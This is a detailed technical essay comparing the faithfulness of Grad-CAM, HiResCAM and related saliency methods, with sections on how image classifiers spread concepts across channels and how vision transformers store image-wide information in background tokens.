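HiResCAM stands for High-Resolution Class Activation Mapping. It keeps the differences in the gradient between positions, but its grid has no more positions than Grad-CAM's.

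HiResCAM has a guarantee for networks with exactly one fully connected layer after the last convolutional layer, provided that we compute the map at that convolutional layer. The score is then

$$S^c = b^c + \sum_{p}\Big(\sum_k w^c_{k,p}A^k_p\Big)$$

The derivative with respect to $A^k_p$ is $w^c_{k,p}$, so the map's value at $p$, before the ReLU, equals the term in brackets. Draelos and Carin compare this to a regression, where multiplying each coefficient by its input gives that input's contribution to a single prediction.

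Like Grad-CAM maps, HiResCAM maps don't depend on how channels encode concepts, because the cancellation in the earlier proof happens at each position and doesn't require averaging.

With a pooled linear head, each channel's gradient at the last convolutional layer is the same at every position, so averaging it changes nothing, and HiResCAM, Grad-CAM and CAM produce the same map. Draelos and Carin list ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets among the networks with such a head. The averaging error can still occur in these networks if Grad-CAM is applied at an earlier layer, where the gradient may vary between positions.

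With more than one fully connected layer, HiResCAM loses its guarantee. Suppose the head adds up the activity of the two dogs and stops counting at 4:

$$S = 4 - \mathrm{ReLU}(4 - A_1 - A_4)$$

For the activations (4, 0, 0, 4), the score is 4. A small change to either nonzero activation does not affect the score, so the gradient is zero and the HiResCAM map is blank. HiResCAM is still guaranteed to leave a position dark if the head receives nothing from it, because the gradient there is zero however many layers follow.

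Draelos and Carin knew of no gradient-based method that produced reliably class-specific maps and had a full guarantee for every convolutional network. For sensitive applications, they recommended CAM with a pooled linear head or HiResCAM with a single fully connected layer.

### The tests on PASCAL VOC

Draelos and Carin compared the two methods on PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection of photographs with hand-drawn outlines of objects from 20 classes. They trained on 7,087 images and tested on 1,449. The two methods would have given identical maps on a standard ResNet or DenseNet, so Draelos and Carin kept the convolutional layers of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121, added another convolutional layer with 512 channels, and attached a single fully connected layer without pooling.

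They first measured the L2 distance (the square root of the summed squared differences) between each map and the locations the network had used. Grad-CAM's mean distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes, both in the modified ResNet. HiResCAM's distance was 0 for every class in both networks.

Those zeros hold by definition, because in a network with one fully connected layer, the HiResCAM map is the list of each position's contribution, and Draelos and Carin used that list as the ground truth. Grad-CAM's figures are more informative because they show that trained networks can produce the averaging error in every class. They don't measure how often the error would lead a viewer to a wrong conclusion.

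A second test measured overlap with the outlined objects by intersection over union, which is the area shared by the highlighted region and the object divided by the total area they cover. Draelos and Carin turned the maps into regions by choosing the best brightness threshold for each method, class and network. Grad-CAM scored higher than HiResCAM in both networks, with 29.4 per cent against 28.9 in the modified DenseNet and 31.8 against 29.1 in the modified ResNet. In the DenseNet, however, HiResCAM did better in nine of the 20 classes.

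The less faithful method therefore scored higher on overlap. Draelos and Carin reject overlap as a test of whether an explanation is correct, as do Sundararajan and colleagues. But Draelos and Carin accept it as a way to judge a network once the map is known to be faithful, and they interpret the low scores as a sign that their networks relied partly on the background. That may be right, but a network that used only a dog's face would also score poorly.

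In the third test, crowd workers compared the two maps for 250 pairs of image and class, without knowing which method had made each map. Five workers answered three questions about each pair, giving 3,750 judgements from 42 people. In all 20 classes, they chose Grad-CAM's highlight more often than HiResCAM's as smoother or rounder, and in 18 they chose it more often as more focused on the object. They usually judged it bigger too. For dogs, they called Grad-CAM's highlight bigger in 71 per cent of judgements and HiResCAM's in 14 per cent, but for potted plants the figures were 22 and 68 per cent.

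Grad-CAM's formula may explain why its maps often look better. A channel that responds to fur may be active over a whole dog, although the head gives it a large weight at only a few positions. Grad-CAM averages these weights into one, which spreads the highlight over all the fur. Draelos and Carin followed a real image through the calculation and similarly found that averaging had given more emphasis to channels that happened to cover more of the object.

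The error can also make a network appear to use the wrong part of an image when it is using the right part. Draelos and Carin show chest scans in which a network called AxialNet detected lung abnormalities. HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, while Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall. A doctor relying on Grad-CAM might therefore have rejected the network. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common the problem is.

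### A network that cannot see the bottom of the image

A fairer test would take its ground truth from outside the methods being compared. Taimeskhanov and colleagues did this by building a network that can't use a known part of the image. They modified VGG-16 so that its last convolutional layer had 14 by 14 positions, then permanently set to zero every weight connecting the bottom nine rows to the first fully connected layer, so that layer receives only the top five rows.

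Those rows still depend on pixels some way below them. Tracing the connections back to the input shows that a strip 54 pixels high along the bottom of the image, 24 per cent of its area, cannot affect the output. The masked network still reached a top-5 accuracy of 87.0 per cent on ImageNet, compared with 90.4 per cent for the same network without the mask. Top-1 accuracy fell from 71.5 to 66.5 per cent. Taimeskhanov and colleagues think the loss was small because ImageNet photographs are centred on their subjects and the upper part contains enough information to classify them.

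They then made two sets of 100 images, each with an animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the unseen strip. For STACK-MIX, they joined the top 170 rows of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom 54 rows of another. These composites have an obvious seam, so for STACK-GEN they used the image generator DALL·E 3 to make pictures of one animal stacked on top of another, and cropped them to put most of the lower animal in the strip.

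To measure how much of a map $\Lambda$ falls in the strip, they used

$$\mu(\Lambda) = \frac{\lVert \Lambda_{\text{strip}} \rVert_2}{\lVert \Lambda \rVert_2}$$

where the double bars denote the square root of the sum of squared values. The ratio is not a share of the map's area or total brightness. A uniformly bright map would score √(54/224), or about 49 per cent. The table gives each method's mean and standard deviation, multiplied by 100.

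| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 ± 13.4 | 21.6 ± 11.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 ± 8.1 | 28.5 ± 7.9 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 ± 9.0 | 22.8 ± 9.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 ± 10.3 | 18.5 ± 10.6 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 ± 7.9 | 32.0 ± 7.8 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 ± 9.9 | 20.8 ± 9.6 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 ± 19.7 | 55.8 ± 21.6 |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

All methods that use one weight per channel highlight the unseen strip to some extent, whether or not they use gradients. Opti-CAM, for example, searches for channel weights that give a high class score when the resulting map is used to mask the image. Eigen-CAM scores about as badly as a uniform map. It extracts the main pattern of activity from the layer without using the head, so it cannot detect the mask.

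The network applies the same convolutional filters to the whole image, so a filter that responds to the upper animal also responds to the lower one. The head doesn't use the lower response, but Grad-CAM gives each channel a single weight, so the map highlights both animals.

Grad-CAM's score of about 22 is well below that of a uniform map, so its maps did concentrate on the visible part. The images were also designed to provoke the error, with a second animal of the same class where the network couldn't use it. But the measure counts only highlights in the bottom 24 per cent of the image, while the head ignores nine of the grid's 14 rows, or 64 per cent of the positions, so it misses highlights over the ignored rows higher up.

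A zero in the HiResCAM map means more here than on PASCAL VOC, since the network's design determines which pixels are unseen. But HiResCAM makes a different error. Its gradient is zero in all nine ignored rows, so the enlarged map is blank over 61 per cent of the image, although only 24 per cent is unseen. The other 37 per cent of the image can influence the answer through positions in the upper rows. The map correctly shows which positions the head ignored, but a viewer would wrongly conclude that the network ignored all the pixels beneath them.

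### The same error before training

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved that Grad-CAM has this problem in a simpler network with random weights. The network has one convolutional layer with $V$ filters, followed by a ReLU, max pooling and one linear layer. They set the linear weights for the lower half of the grid to zero, and drew all the other weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\tau$. If $V$ is greater than 20, the expected Grad-CAM value at position $(i,j)$ satisfies

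$$\mathbb{E}[L_{ij}] \;\ge\; \frac{V-20}{\sqrt{V}}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\,\lVert m_{ij}\rVert_2$$

Here $h \times w$ and $h' \times w'$ are the sizes of a channel before and after pooling, and $m_{ij}$ is the patch of the image beneath position $(i, j)$. Grad-CAM's expected value is positive wherever the patch is not completely black, even in the half that the head ignores.

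The proof depends on the ReLU at the end of Grad-CAM. Each channel's weight is an average of random numbers centred on zero, so the weighted sum of the channels at any position is as likely to be negative as positive. The ReLU sets negative sums to zero, so the expected value is positive. The condition on $V$ comes only from an inequality that simplifies the final expression, and the exact expectation is positive with fewer filters too.

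The right-hand side does not depend on whether the position is in the upper or lower half, so two identical patches, one that the head uses and one that it ignores, have the same expected brightness in the map. Training could in principle have removed the problem, which is why the experiment with the masked VGG-16 matters.

### Why the randomisation checks miss it

Grad-CAM passed the randomisation tests that guided backpropagation failed. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top down, and compared the new maps with the original at each stage. They also randomised single layers, leaving the others intact. In a separate test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained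 on the correct labels.

Randomizing the network's weights changed Grad-CAM's maps, and training on shuffled labels made them more disconnected. But by the structural similarity index, a measure of visual similarity, Grad-CAM's maps for the ImageNet network stayed about as close to the originals as those of the guided methods that failed.

The example with two dogs shows how a method can pass the randomisation test and still be wrong. Replacing the weights (2, 0, 0, 0) with random numbers will usually change their average. If the new average is negative, the map goes dark. In a layer with many channels, the relative brightness of different places will change as well. Grad-CAM therefore responds to the randomisation, but only through the change in the average.

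Moving the weight to the other corner changes the weights to (0, 0, 0, 2). The score is still 8, but it now comes entirely from the second dog. The average weight is still 0.5, so Grad-CAM again produces (2, 0, 0, 2), even though the two networks rely on different dogs.

Adebayo and colleagues proposed rejecting a method for a task if its output stays the same under a change that matters for that task. By this standard, Grad-CAM is unsuitable for finding out which dog such a head used. Shuffling the head's weights among positions would have revealed the problem, whereas full randomisation hides it by also changing the average. Neither test could have revealed it in Inception v3, the network they used for ImageNet, because that network has a pooled linear head.

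*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) advises users of Grad-CAM to randomise weights and labels, report which layer they used, run deletion and insertion tests, and compare the maps with expert annotations. A deletion test could reveal the averaging error, because covering the second dog would leave the score at 8. Comparing the maps with annotations could increase misplaced trust in Grad-CAM, because its spread-out highlights sometimes match the object better than faithful highlights do.

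### Replies and repairs

When Grad-CAM highlights an animal in a strip of the image that the network cannot see, the error is more than a loss of detail. Recent surveys, however, often treat averaging as a problem of detail. *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026) states, correctly, that averaging makes Grad-CAM's maps coarse, so that they miss small or faint features.

Some users have already changed methods. *On Thin Ice* (2025), a study of wildlife detection in aerial photographs, used HiResCAM and LayerCAM because neither averages over positions, and the animals were often small or partly hidden. Like HiResCAM, LayerCAM multiplies gradients and activations position by position, so it leaves ignored positions dark. But it discards negative gradients first, so its maps, like those of the other methods that do this, depend on how the channels encode concepts.

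For other users, changing methods makes little difference. *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026) compared the two methods on images made from malware. The maps were so similar that the study used only Grad-CAM for its measurements, although it predicts larger differences at intermediate layers. Close agreement is reassuring for the network tested, but it is not evidence about a network with a different head.

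*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) gives the most direct defence of averaging. Shapley values divide the result of a cooperative game among its players, giving each player the average of what it adds over every order in which the players could join. Cai treats the positions as players and the class score as the result. If the score is approximately linear, each position adds its gradient times its activation, no matter when it joins. HiResCAM's values before the ReLU are therefore the Shapley values of the linear approximation.

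Cai still sees a use for Grad-CAM. Gradients in deep networks can be noisy or close to zero, while activations preserve the layout of the image more dependably. Averaging the gradients lets more of that layout into the map, though it may divide credit among positions less fairly. The argument is reasonable when the gradient is unreliable, but it doesn't support using Grad-CAM with a single fully connected layer, where the gradient is exactly the weight the network used, so there is no noise to remove.

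Cai's method, ShapleyCAM, adds second derivatives to the approximation. Cai reports that this typically improved explanations in tests on 12 networks with six measures. It doesn't help with the head whose score is capped at 4. There, each dog's exact Shapley value is 2, because whichever is added first raises the score by 4 and the other adds nothing. But the score is flat around the actual activations, so its first and second derivatives are both zero, and ShapleyCAM assigns both dogs zero.

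*Not All CAMs Are Complete* proposes another replacement, Expected Grad-CAM, which averages gradients over altered versions of the input and aims for completeness. Completeness is a useful check on the total. In the example with two dogs, Grad-CAM's values add up to 4 although the score is 8. But the map (4, 0, 0, 4) adds up to 8 and still assigns half of the score to a dog that the head ignored.

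## How widely trained image classifiers spread a concept over channels

In the ear-and-grass example, we chose the code. To find out what code a trained network uses, researchers compare its channels' activations with photographs in which people have outlined and labeled the contents. The answer depends a good deal on whether they look for the best single channel or combine several.

### Channels that match one concept

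In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) compared each channel of several networks with 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. They set each channel's threshold so that its activation exceeded it at only 0.5 per cent of positions across their image collection. They then enlarged the channel's grid, marked the positions above the threshold, and measured the marked area's overlap with each concept's outlined area by intersection over union. A channel counted as a detector if its overlap with any concept exceeded 0.04.

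An overlap threshold of 0.04 is low. If the marked region and the outline are equally large, they need to share only about 8 per cent of their area. Even so, the labels were not arbitrary. In the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, people could consistently interpret 194 of the 256 channels. For these channels, raters accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels, compared with 91 per cent of the labels written by people.

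Earlier work had found single units no easier to interpret than random combinations of units. Bau and colleagues tested this by applying a random rotation to the 256 channels, and the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent. Such a rotation need not change the network's outputs or its Grad-CAM maps, as the channel-mixing proof shows. The follow-up paper *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) likewise concludes that units are significantly more interpretable than we would expect arbitrary axes to be.

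Training can align channels with concepts, but accuracy doesn't require it. Batch normalisation, which standardises activations during training, greatly reduced the number of concept detectors in AlexNet but barely changed its accuracy (50.5 per cent with it and 50.0 without).

A channel counted as a dog detector may hold only part of what the layer encodes about dogs. It may also respond to other things, which the count would not show because Bau and colleagues kept only the best label for each channel.

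### Concepts that need several channels

In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) used the same image collection to compare single AlexNet channels with weighted combinations of channels. For each of 682 concepts outlined in the images, they marked where each channel was strongly active and learned one weight per channel so that the weighted sum would reproduce the outline. On separate images, the combination from the last convolutional layer did at least as well as the best single channel for 75.7 per cent of concepts, and for 88.1 per cent when the task was only to say whether the concept was present. Most of the exceptions were tiny objects or concepts with few training examples.

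A concept rarely needed the whole layer, however. Performance at outlining objects peaked with 16 of the 256 channels. Parts and materials needed 8, and colours needed 128. Recognising that a concept was present took about 50 channels for most categories but about 15 for scenes. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) later used codes with one, 16 and all channels as baselines for its own method, which also fits codes to individual images.

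A single channel could also respond to several concepts. One channel in the last layer responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. In the first layer, about 15 per cent of channels were each the best match for at least 20 concepts.

These results are compatible with Network Dissection. In the last layer, for 82 per cent of concepts, the channels that matched the concept best on their own also tended to get the largest weights in the combination. So a "dog detector" is often one of the most heavily weighted channels in a group that together represents dogs. But because these weights were learned separately from the network, they show only that the layer contains the information, not that the network's own head uses it in the same way.

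Xie, Sarker and colleagues (2017), in *Relating Input Concepts to Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, looked for small groups of channels that matched a concept and asked whether those groups mattered to the decision. They projected each of 256 channels back to the pixels that had activated it. For each concept, they then added channels one at a time, choosing whichever most improved the overlap with the concept's outline, and stopped when the gain was 0.01 or less. The overlap averaged 0.315 across 800 photographs of 16 kinds of scene, containing 370 concepts. In one bedroom photograph, it was 0.802 for the bed and 0.225 for the stairs.

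Scenes whose contents the network represented well were only slightly more likely to be classified correctly (a correlation of 0.187). With 16 scene types, we can't distinguish that from no relationship. Any relationship might be weak because some well-represented features don't help identify the scene. For example, the network represented the floors and ceilings of airport terminals well, but most indoor scenes have those. The overlap scores are probably too high, because the program chose the channels using the same outline it scored them against.

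### Different codes in the same units

A layer can also encode some attributes much more strongly than others. Parde, Hill and colleagues (2020), in *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification*, studied a network layer that describes each face with 512 units. The layer has no spatial positions, so it can't produce a map, but it lets us study how attributes are encoded separately from where they appear in the image.

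Parde and colleagues kept random subsets of the units and tested whether the network could still match photographs of the same person. They measured the probability that the network scores two photographs of one person as more similar than photographs of two different people, so guessing would give 0.5. The result was nearly 1.0 with all 512 units, 0.95 with 16, 0.80 with four, and 0.72 with two.

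Predicting gender and viewpoint took many more units. The full set predicted a person's gender correctly 91.1 per cent of the time and the angle of the head to within 7.35 degrees. A set of 32 units predicted the angle no better than chance.

Identity accounted for 69.1 per cent of the variation in an average unit's response, gender for 0.45 per cent and viewpoint for 0.20 per cent. The gap is very large even though the figure for identity is somewhat inflated. Sorting about 22,000 photographs at random into 3,531 groups would by itself account for roughly 16 per cent of the variation.

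The units' responses were almost uncorrelated, so the units weren't copies of one another. Each unit helped to tell many people apart, rather than standing for one person, and also carried a little information about gender and viewpoint. This is a distributed code, although each unit is unusually informative about identity. Identity, gender and viewpoint separated much better along directions that combine all the units than along single units. The network keeps enough information about viewpoint to recover the angle of the head, but someone who inspected the units one at a time would probably conclude that it discards viewpoint.

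### Projecting one channel back to the photograph

In the preprint *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, independent researcher Shu (2026) goes further and claims that each deep channel retains the whole scene.

The method starts with the activations of one channel, $h_i$, and sets all other channels to zero. It multiplies these activations by the network's derivatives, working backward to the image $X$:

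$$\Big(\frac{\partial h_i}{\partial X}\Big)^{T} h_i = \nabla_X\,\tfrac12\lVert h_i\rVert^2$$

The result is a picture of the pixel changes that would most strengthen the channel's current response. These pictures are very noisy, partly because layers that shrink the grid leave regular gaps during the backward pass. Shu therefore places a corrector at each boundary between stages of the network and after the backward pass through its first layers. Each corrector subtracts a grid's mean, standardises its spread, and applies a learned scale and offset.

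Shu trains these scales and offsets for 10,000 steps, leaving the network itself unchanged. The aim is for the channels' pictures, weighted by how active each channel is, to add up to the original photograph. Afterwards, the same pictures $V_i$ can be added with the classifier's weights $w^c_i$ instead, giving a reconstruction for class $c$:

$$\hat X^c = \sum_{w^c_i>0} w^c_i V_i \;+\; \sum_{w^c_i<0} w^c_i V_i$$

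Shu did this for ResNet-18, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and ConvNeXt-Base, using photographs of 200 bird species and 37 breeds of cat and dog, and measured the share of the reconstruction's squared pixel values that lay inside the animal's outline. In all four networks, the positive and negative halves each showed the animal and its background, while their sum concentrated on the animal. In one analysis of ConvNeXt-Base on the birds, the share was 0.425 for each half and 0.722 for the sum. The animals occupy roughly 40 to 55 per cent of the photographs, so the halves were no more concentrated on the bird than a uniform grey image would be.

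A small example shows how this can happen. Take a picture with two places, animal and background. One channel's picture is (5, 4) and has a weight of 1. Another's is (4, 4) and has a weight of −1. The halves are (5, 4) and (−4, −4), so both cover the whole scene, but they add up to (1, 0). Shu calls this destructive interference. Each channel's picture consists of a shared scene $B$ and a remainder $\delta_i$:

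$$V_i = C_i B + \delta_i, \qquad \hat X^c = B\sum_i w^c_i C_i + \sum_i w^c_i\delta_i$$

If the weighted $C_i$ sum to about zero, the scene the channels share cancels out, leaving only their differences. The surplus grass in our recoded network cancelled in the same way.

### Whether the scene comes from the channel

The equation above is exact, but it doesn't establish whether the shared scene was in the channels or came from the way Shu made the pictures. Training rewarded the correctors for reproducing the photograph, and each step used only eight sampled channels, which pushes every channel's picture toward the whole scene. Every picture also passes back through the same early layers, whose derivatives depend on the photograph and may supply its edges regardless of what the deep channel contains.

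The correctors have no spatial filters, which counts in their favour. They apply one scale and one offset to a whole grid, which can't produce the shape of a bird, so the spatial detail must come from the network's activations and derivatives. It is still unclear whether that detail comes from the deep channel or from the layers below it.

Shu found that a single shared pattern accounted for 77.4 per cent of the energy in the channels' pictures for ConvNeXt-Base on birds, and 95.9 per cent for ResNet-50 on pets. In scrambled versions and other artificial comparisons, the highest figures were 15.2 and 19.7 per cent. The resemblance between the pictures is therefore real, but scrambling finished pictures doesn't test whether the correctors or the early layers created it.

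Untrained correctors provide a better test. Their pictures were spread almost as widely over the image but hardly resembled it. Structural similarity to the bird photographs was 0.014 before training and 0.378 after, so the correctors had to learn to produce a recognisable scene.

The training objective also affected how much of the scene each channel showed. When Shu added a weak penalty for spreading energy widely, a measure of spread fell from 0.894 to 0.739 on the birds, and the reconstruction improved, with structural similarity rising to 0.472. On the pets, the spread fell less and similarity dropped slightly. The bird result suggests that the full-scene pictures are not a fixed property of the channels.

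The sum may also concentrate on the animal for a less interesting reason. If the pictures are nearly identical, any set of weights that roughly balances will cancel most of what they share, and the remainder may be largest on the animal because the animal has more detail. Repeating the sum with shuffled class weights would test this. In ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, the sum showed no such gain over the two halves, so the finding doesn't extend to every image classifier.

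Removing channels gives firmer evidence that the pictures are related to the network's behaviour. Shu ranked channels by how much of their picture's energy lay on the tail in one photograph of a Birman cat, then removed them in that order for all the Birman test images. With 70 per cent of channels removed, the probability of "Birman" was 0.61 when the highest-ranked were removed first, 0.83 when the order was random, and 0.88 when the lowest-ranked were removed first. At least for this breed, the pictures distinguish channels that matter more from those that matter less.

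The preprint's best evidence for spreading over channels comes from a test without the correctors. Shu removed channels from the last layer and trained a new linear classifier on those left. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, ConvNeXt-Base scored 88.23 per cent with all 1,024 channels and 87.51 per cent with a random tenth of them. Information about the classes must therefore be available in many different subsets of channels. But this varies with the network and task. On dog breeds, keeping only a random tenth of DenseNet-121's channels reduced accuracy from 78.99 to 57.63 per cent. The test doesn't by itself show that concepts share channels, because redundant copies of a localised code could also survive such removals.

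### Scores against the CAM methods

Shu also turned the class reconstructions into saliency maps and compared them with CAM methods on ConvNeXt-Base. In the deletion test, where a lower score means the class score fell faster, Shu's maps scored 0.164 on the birds and 0.384 on the pets, compared with 0.409 and 0.571 for the best CAM method. The table gives the overlap with the animal's outline and how often the brightest pixel lay on the animal.

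| Method | Overlap, birds | Overlap, pets | Brightest pixel on animal, birds | Brightest pixel on animal, pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.401 | 0.294 | 0.614 | 0.379 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.345 | 0.245 | 0.705 | 0.347 |
| Score-CAM | 0.576 | 0.470 | 0.544 | 0.409 |
| Shu's method | 0.319 | 0.428 | 0.888 | 0.460 |

Shu's maps thus had the best deletion scores but the lowest overlap on the birds. This could happen if the network relies on small details rather than the whole animal, but the deletion scores don't show that it does. ConvNeXt-Base's last grid has 7 by 7 positions, so deleting by a CAM map removes large smooth patches, while Shu's map can pick out individual pixels. Removing scattered pixels from edges may lower the network's score merely by making the image look strange, as Sundararajan and colleagues warned.

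A pixel chosen at random would land on the animal about 40 to 55 per cent of the time, so in the last column no method clearly beat chance on the pets, and Grad-CAM did worse. This casts some doubt on how the comparison was set up.

### A bright place that holds another concept

Sharing channels doesn't by itself distort a Grad-CAM map, but the head for one concept may also respond to another. Suppose a layer has two channels, in which "dog" has the direction (1, 0) and "cat" has the direction (0.6, 0.8). The head for "dog" uses the dog direction, (1, 0), as its weights.

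A photograph has a dog of strength 3 at the top left and a cat of strength 5 at the bottom right. The activations at the dog are (3, 0). At the cat they are 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). The class activation map is therefore

$$1\times(3,0,0,3) + 0\times(0,0,0,4) = (3,0,0,3)$$

and both animals are equally bright. The map is faithful, because the cat really does supply half of the score for "dog", and removing it would halve the score. Yet a viewer who sees a bright patch on a map for "dog" will take it for evidence of a dog. If the patch covers fur or a leg, nothing in the heatmap will correct that impression. The activations do differ, since the second channel is 4 at the cat and 0 at the dog, but the head gives that channel no weight, so the difference never reaches the map.

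With only two concepts, the head could avoid the mistake. The weights (1, −0.75) give 1 for a dog and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 for a cat, and the map becomes (3, 0, 0, 0). Adding "grass" with the direction (0, 1) puts three concepts in two channels. The same weights still give 0 for a cat but −0.75 for grass, so grass of strength 4 would cancel the dog's entire contribution to the score. No weights can give a nonzero score for a dog and 0 for both a cat and grass. Training would presumably favour weights that keep the interference small between things that often appear together.

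Fong and Vedaldi's weights suggest which concepts are likely to interfere. They compared pairs of concepts by the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, "dog" had a cosine of 0.81 with "cat" and 0.73 with "horse", compared with 0.6 for the directions in our example. The comparison is loose because Fong and Vedaldi fitted their weights to outline each animal, and the classifier's head may use different weights that separate dogs from cats better.

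A viewer needs to know the concept directions as well as the class score to tell a dog from interference. Methods that draw a separate map for each concept are meant to provide these directions.

### A green square that isn't there

Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025), in *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, suspected that superposition causes a known fault in CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. CLIP often fails to bind attributes to objects, so it may confuse a red square with a red circle. The researchers computed Grad-CAM maps of the matching score for an image containing a green circle and a red square. The map for "a green circle" marked the circle. The map for "a green square", which the image doesn't contain, marked both shapes. In a photograph of a dog behind a flower pot, the map for "a dog" highlighted the face and paws, while the map for "a dog behind a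 pot" had highlights scattered over the dog, the pot and the background.

The map for "a green square" may well be faithful, since the circle matches "green" and the square matches "square". But a model could produce this map without superposition. If "green" and "square" each have their own channel and the score adds them, the green circle and the red square each contribute 1, so both light up even though the code is perfectly localised. A real green square would contribute 2. The map shows that the model credits the two attributes separately, but it doesn't show how the channels encode them.

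Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues examined 24,576 neurons in CLIP's image encoder, using 500 artificial images of coloured shapes. For each neuron, they took the 30 images that activated it most and counted how often each of 16 features (five shapes, six colours and five locations) appeared. Some neurons favoured a few features. One in the 16th block responded to circles, squares and the colour pink. The researchers present this as superposition, which is plausible, although the neuron could also be responding to something these shapes have in common.

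They then measured superposition for each pair of features, using the 1,000 most selective neurons. Pairs with more superposition tended to lie closer together in CLIP's final representation of the image, and a simple classifier confused them more often. The authors call the correlation weak and say it needs further study.

A more basic problem is that their measure gives the same score whether two features use separate neurons or share them. It adds up each neuron's preferences for the two features, and a neuron's preferences for all 16 features sum to 1. If one neuron responds only to red and another only to squares, the pair scores 1 + 1 = 2. If both neurons respond half to red and half to squares, the pair also scores 2. Even a strong correlation would therefore not have shown that superposition causes the binding errors.

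Another difficulty was that the activity of the neuron in the 16th block was often not centred on the shapes it responded to. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues suggest that the encoder's attention layers had moved information to other positions, including patches of background.

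## Vision transformers that keep image-wide information at background patches

Overlaying an enlarged Grad-CAM grid on a photograph assumes that each grid position holds information about the image patch beneath it. This is roughly true of convolutional networks because their layers connect in a way that keeps information in place. Vision transformers, including the CLIP encoder that Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues studied, have no such connections.

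### The area behind one position

The theoretical receptive field of a position is the part of the image that can affect its value. Each 3 by 3 filter widens it, and each pooling layer makes later filters widen it by more. In VGG-16's last convolutional layer, neighbouring positions are 16 pixels apart, but each has a theoretical receptive field 196 pixels wide, most of the width of a 224-pixel image. This is why the top five rows of the grid in Taimeskhanov and colleagues' masked network depended on the top 170 rows of pixels, although the patches for those five rows end at pixel row 80.

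But most of that area has little influence. Suppose ten layers each average every cell of a one-dimensional image with its two neighbours. A cell in the last layer then has a theoretical receptive field 21 cells wide. There are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 routes from the input to that cell, all weighted equally. Only one route starts at the far left of the field, while 8,953 start at the middle cell. The middle 11 cells account for 97 per cent of the routes.

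A unit's effective receptive field is the part of its theoretical receptive field that has an appreciable influence on it. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) shows that the distribution of influence within the theoretical field approaches a bell curve as layers are added, and that the effective field is only a fraction of the theoretical one. *On Optimizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks by Evolutionary Computing* (2018) reports that the effective field grows during training. *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* (2017) instead uses "effective" for the whole area that could have an influence.

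Laying the grid over the photograph is therefore a reasonable but imprecise approximation for a convolutional network. HiResCAM's guarantee doesn't make it more precise, because the guarantee applies to positions in the grid, not to pixels.

### Patches, tokens and attention

A vision transformer cuts the image into non-overlapping square patches. With 16-pixel patches, a 224-pixel image gives a 14-by-14 grid of 196 patches. The network turns the pixels of each patch into a list of several hundred numbers, called a token, and adds a code for the patch's place in the grid. Each patch token is one position, and its entries are the channels. Many transformers also have a class token, which belongs to no patch and is passed to the head at the end. Others pass the head the average of the patch tokens instead.

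Attention layers let tokens exchange information. The network compares token $t$ with every token $s$ and turns the results into weights $p_{ts}$ that add up to 1. It then updates the token:

$$h_t = x_t + \sum_s p_{ts}\,v_s$$

Here $x_t$ is the token's previous content, and $v_s$, called the value, is a linear function of token $s$. Real layers compute several sets of weights in parallel. A small network also processes each token separately between attention layers.

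After one attention layer, each token's theoretical receptive field is the whole image, and the formula has no term that gives nearby patches more weight. The term $x_t$ carries a token's own content forward, but later layers can overwrite that content.

### Tokens with unusually large norms

The best-known evidence that transformers move information in this way comes from *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023). DINO and its successor DINOv2 are transformers trained on images without labels. LOST, a method that finds objects using a network's internal features, worked well with DINO but poorly with DINOv2, whose attention maps had bright spots on empty background. Darcet and colleagues traced the spots to tokens with a very large norm (the square root of the sum of a token's squared entries).

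In the largest DINOv2 model, most patch tokens had norms below 100, but a separate group had norms roughly ten times the usual size. Darcet and colleagues chose a cutoff of 150 by hand and found 2.37 per cent of tokens above it. These tokens usually lay on patches that closely resembled their neighbours, such as plain background, and often near the border. They emerged around layer 15 of 40, and only after a third of training. The three largest of the six DINOv2 sizes had them. Smaller versions of DeiT-III, which learns from labels, and OpenCLIP, which learns from images paired with text, also had them, but DINO did not.

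Darcet and colleagues trained linear classifiers that took a single token as input to find out what the tokens contained. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy in per cent.

| Predicted from one token | Ordinary patch token | High-norm patch token | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token's own position | 41.7 | 22.8 | – |
| Type of aircraft | 17.1 | 79.1 | 87.3 |
| Type of car | 10.8 | 85.2 | 91.5 |
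| ImageNet class | 65.8 | 69.0 | 86.0 |

The high-norm tokens contained much more information about the whole image and less about their own location. They were also less useful for reconstructing the pixels of their patch. Darcet and colleagues concluded that large transformers reuse tokens from uninformative patches to store and process information about the whole image.

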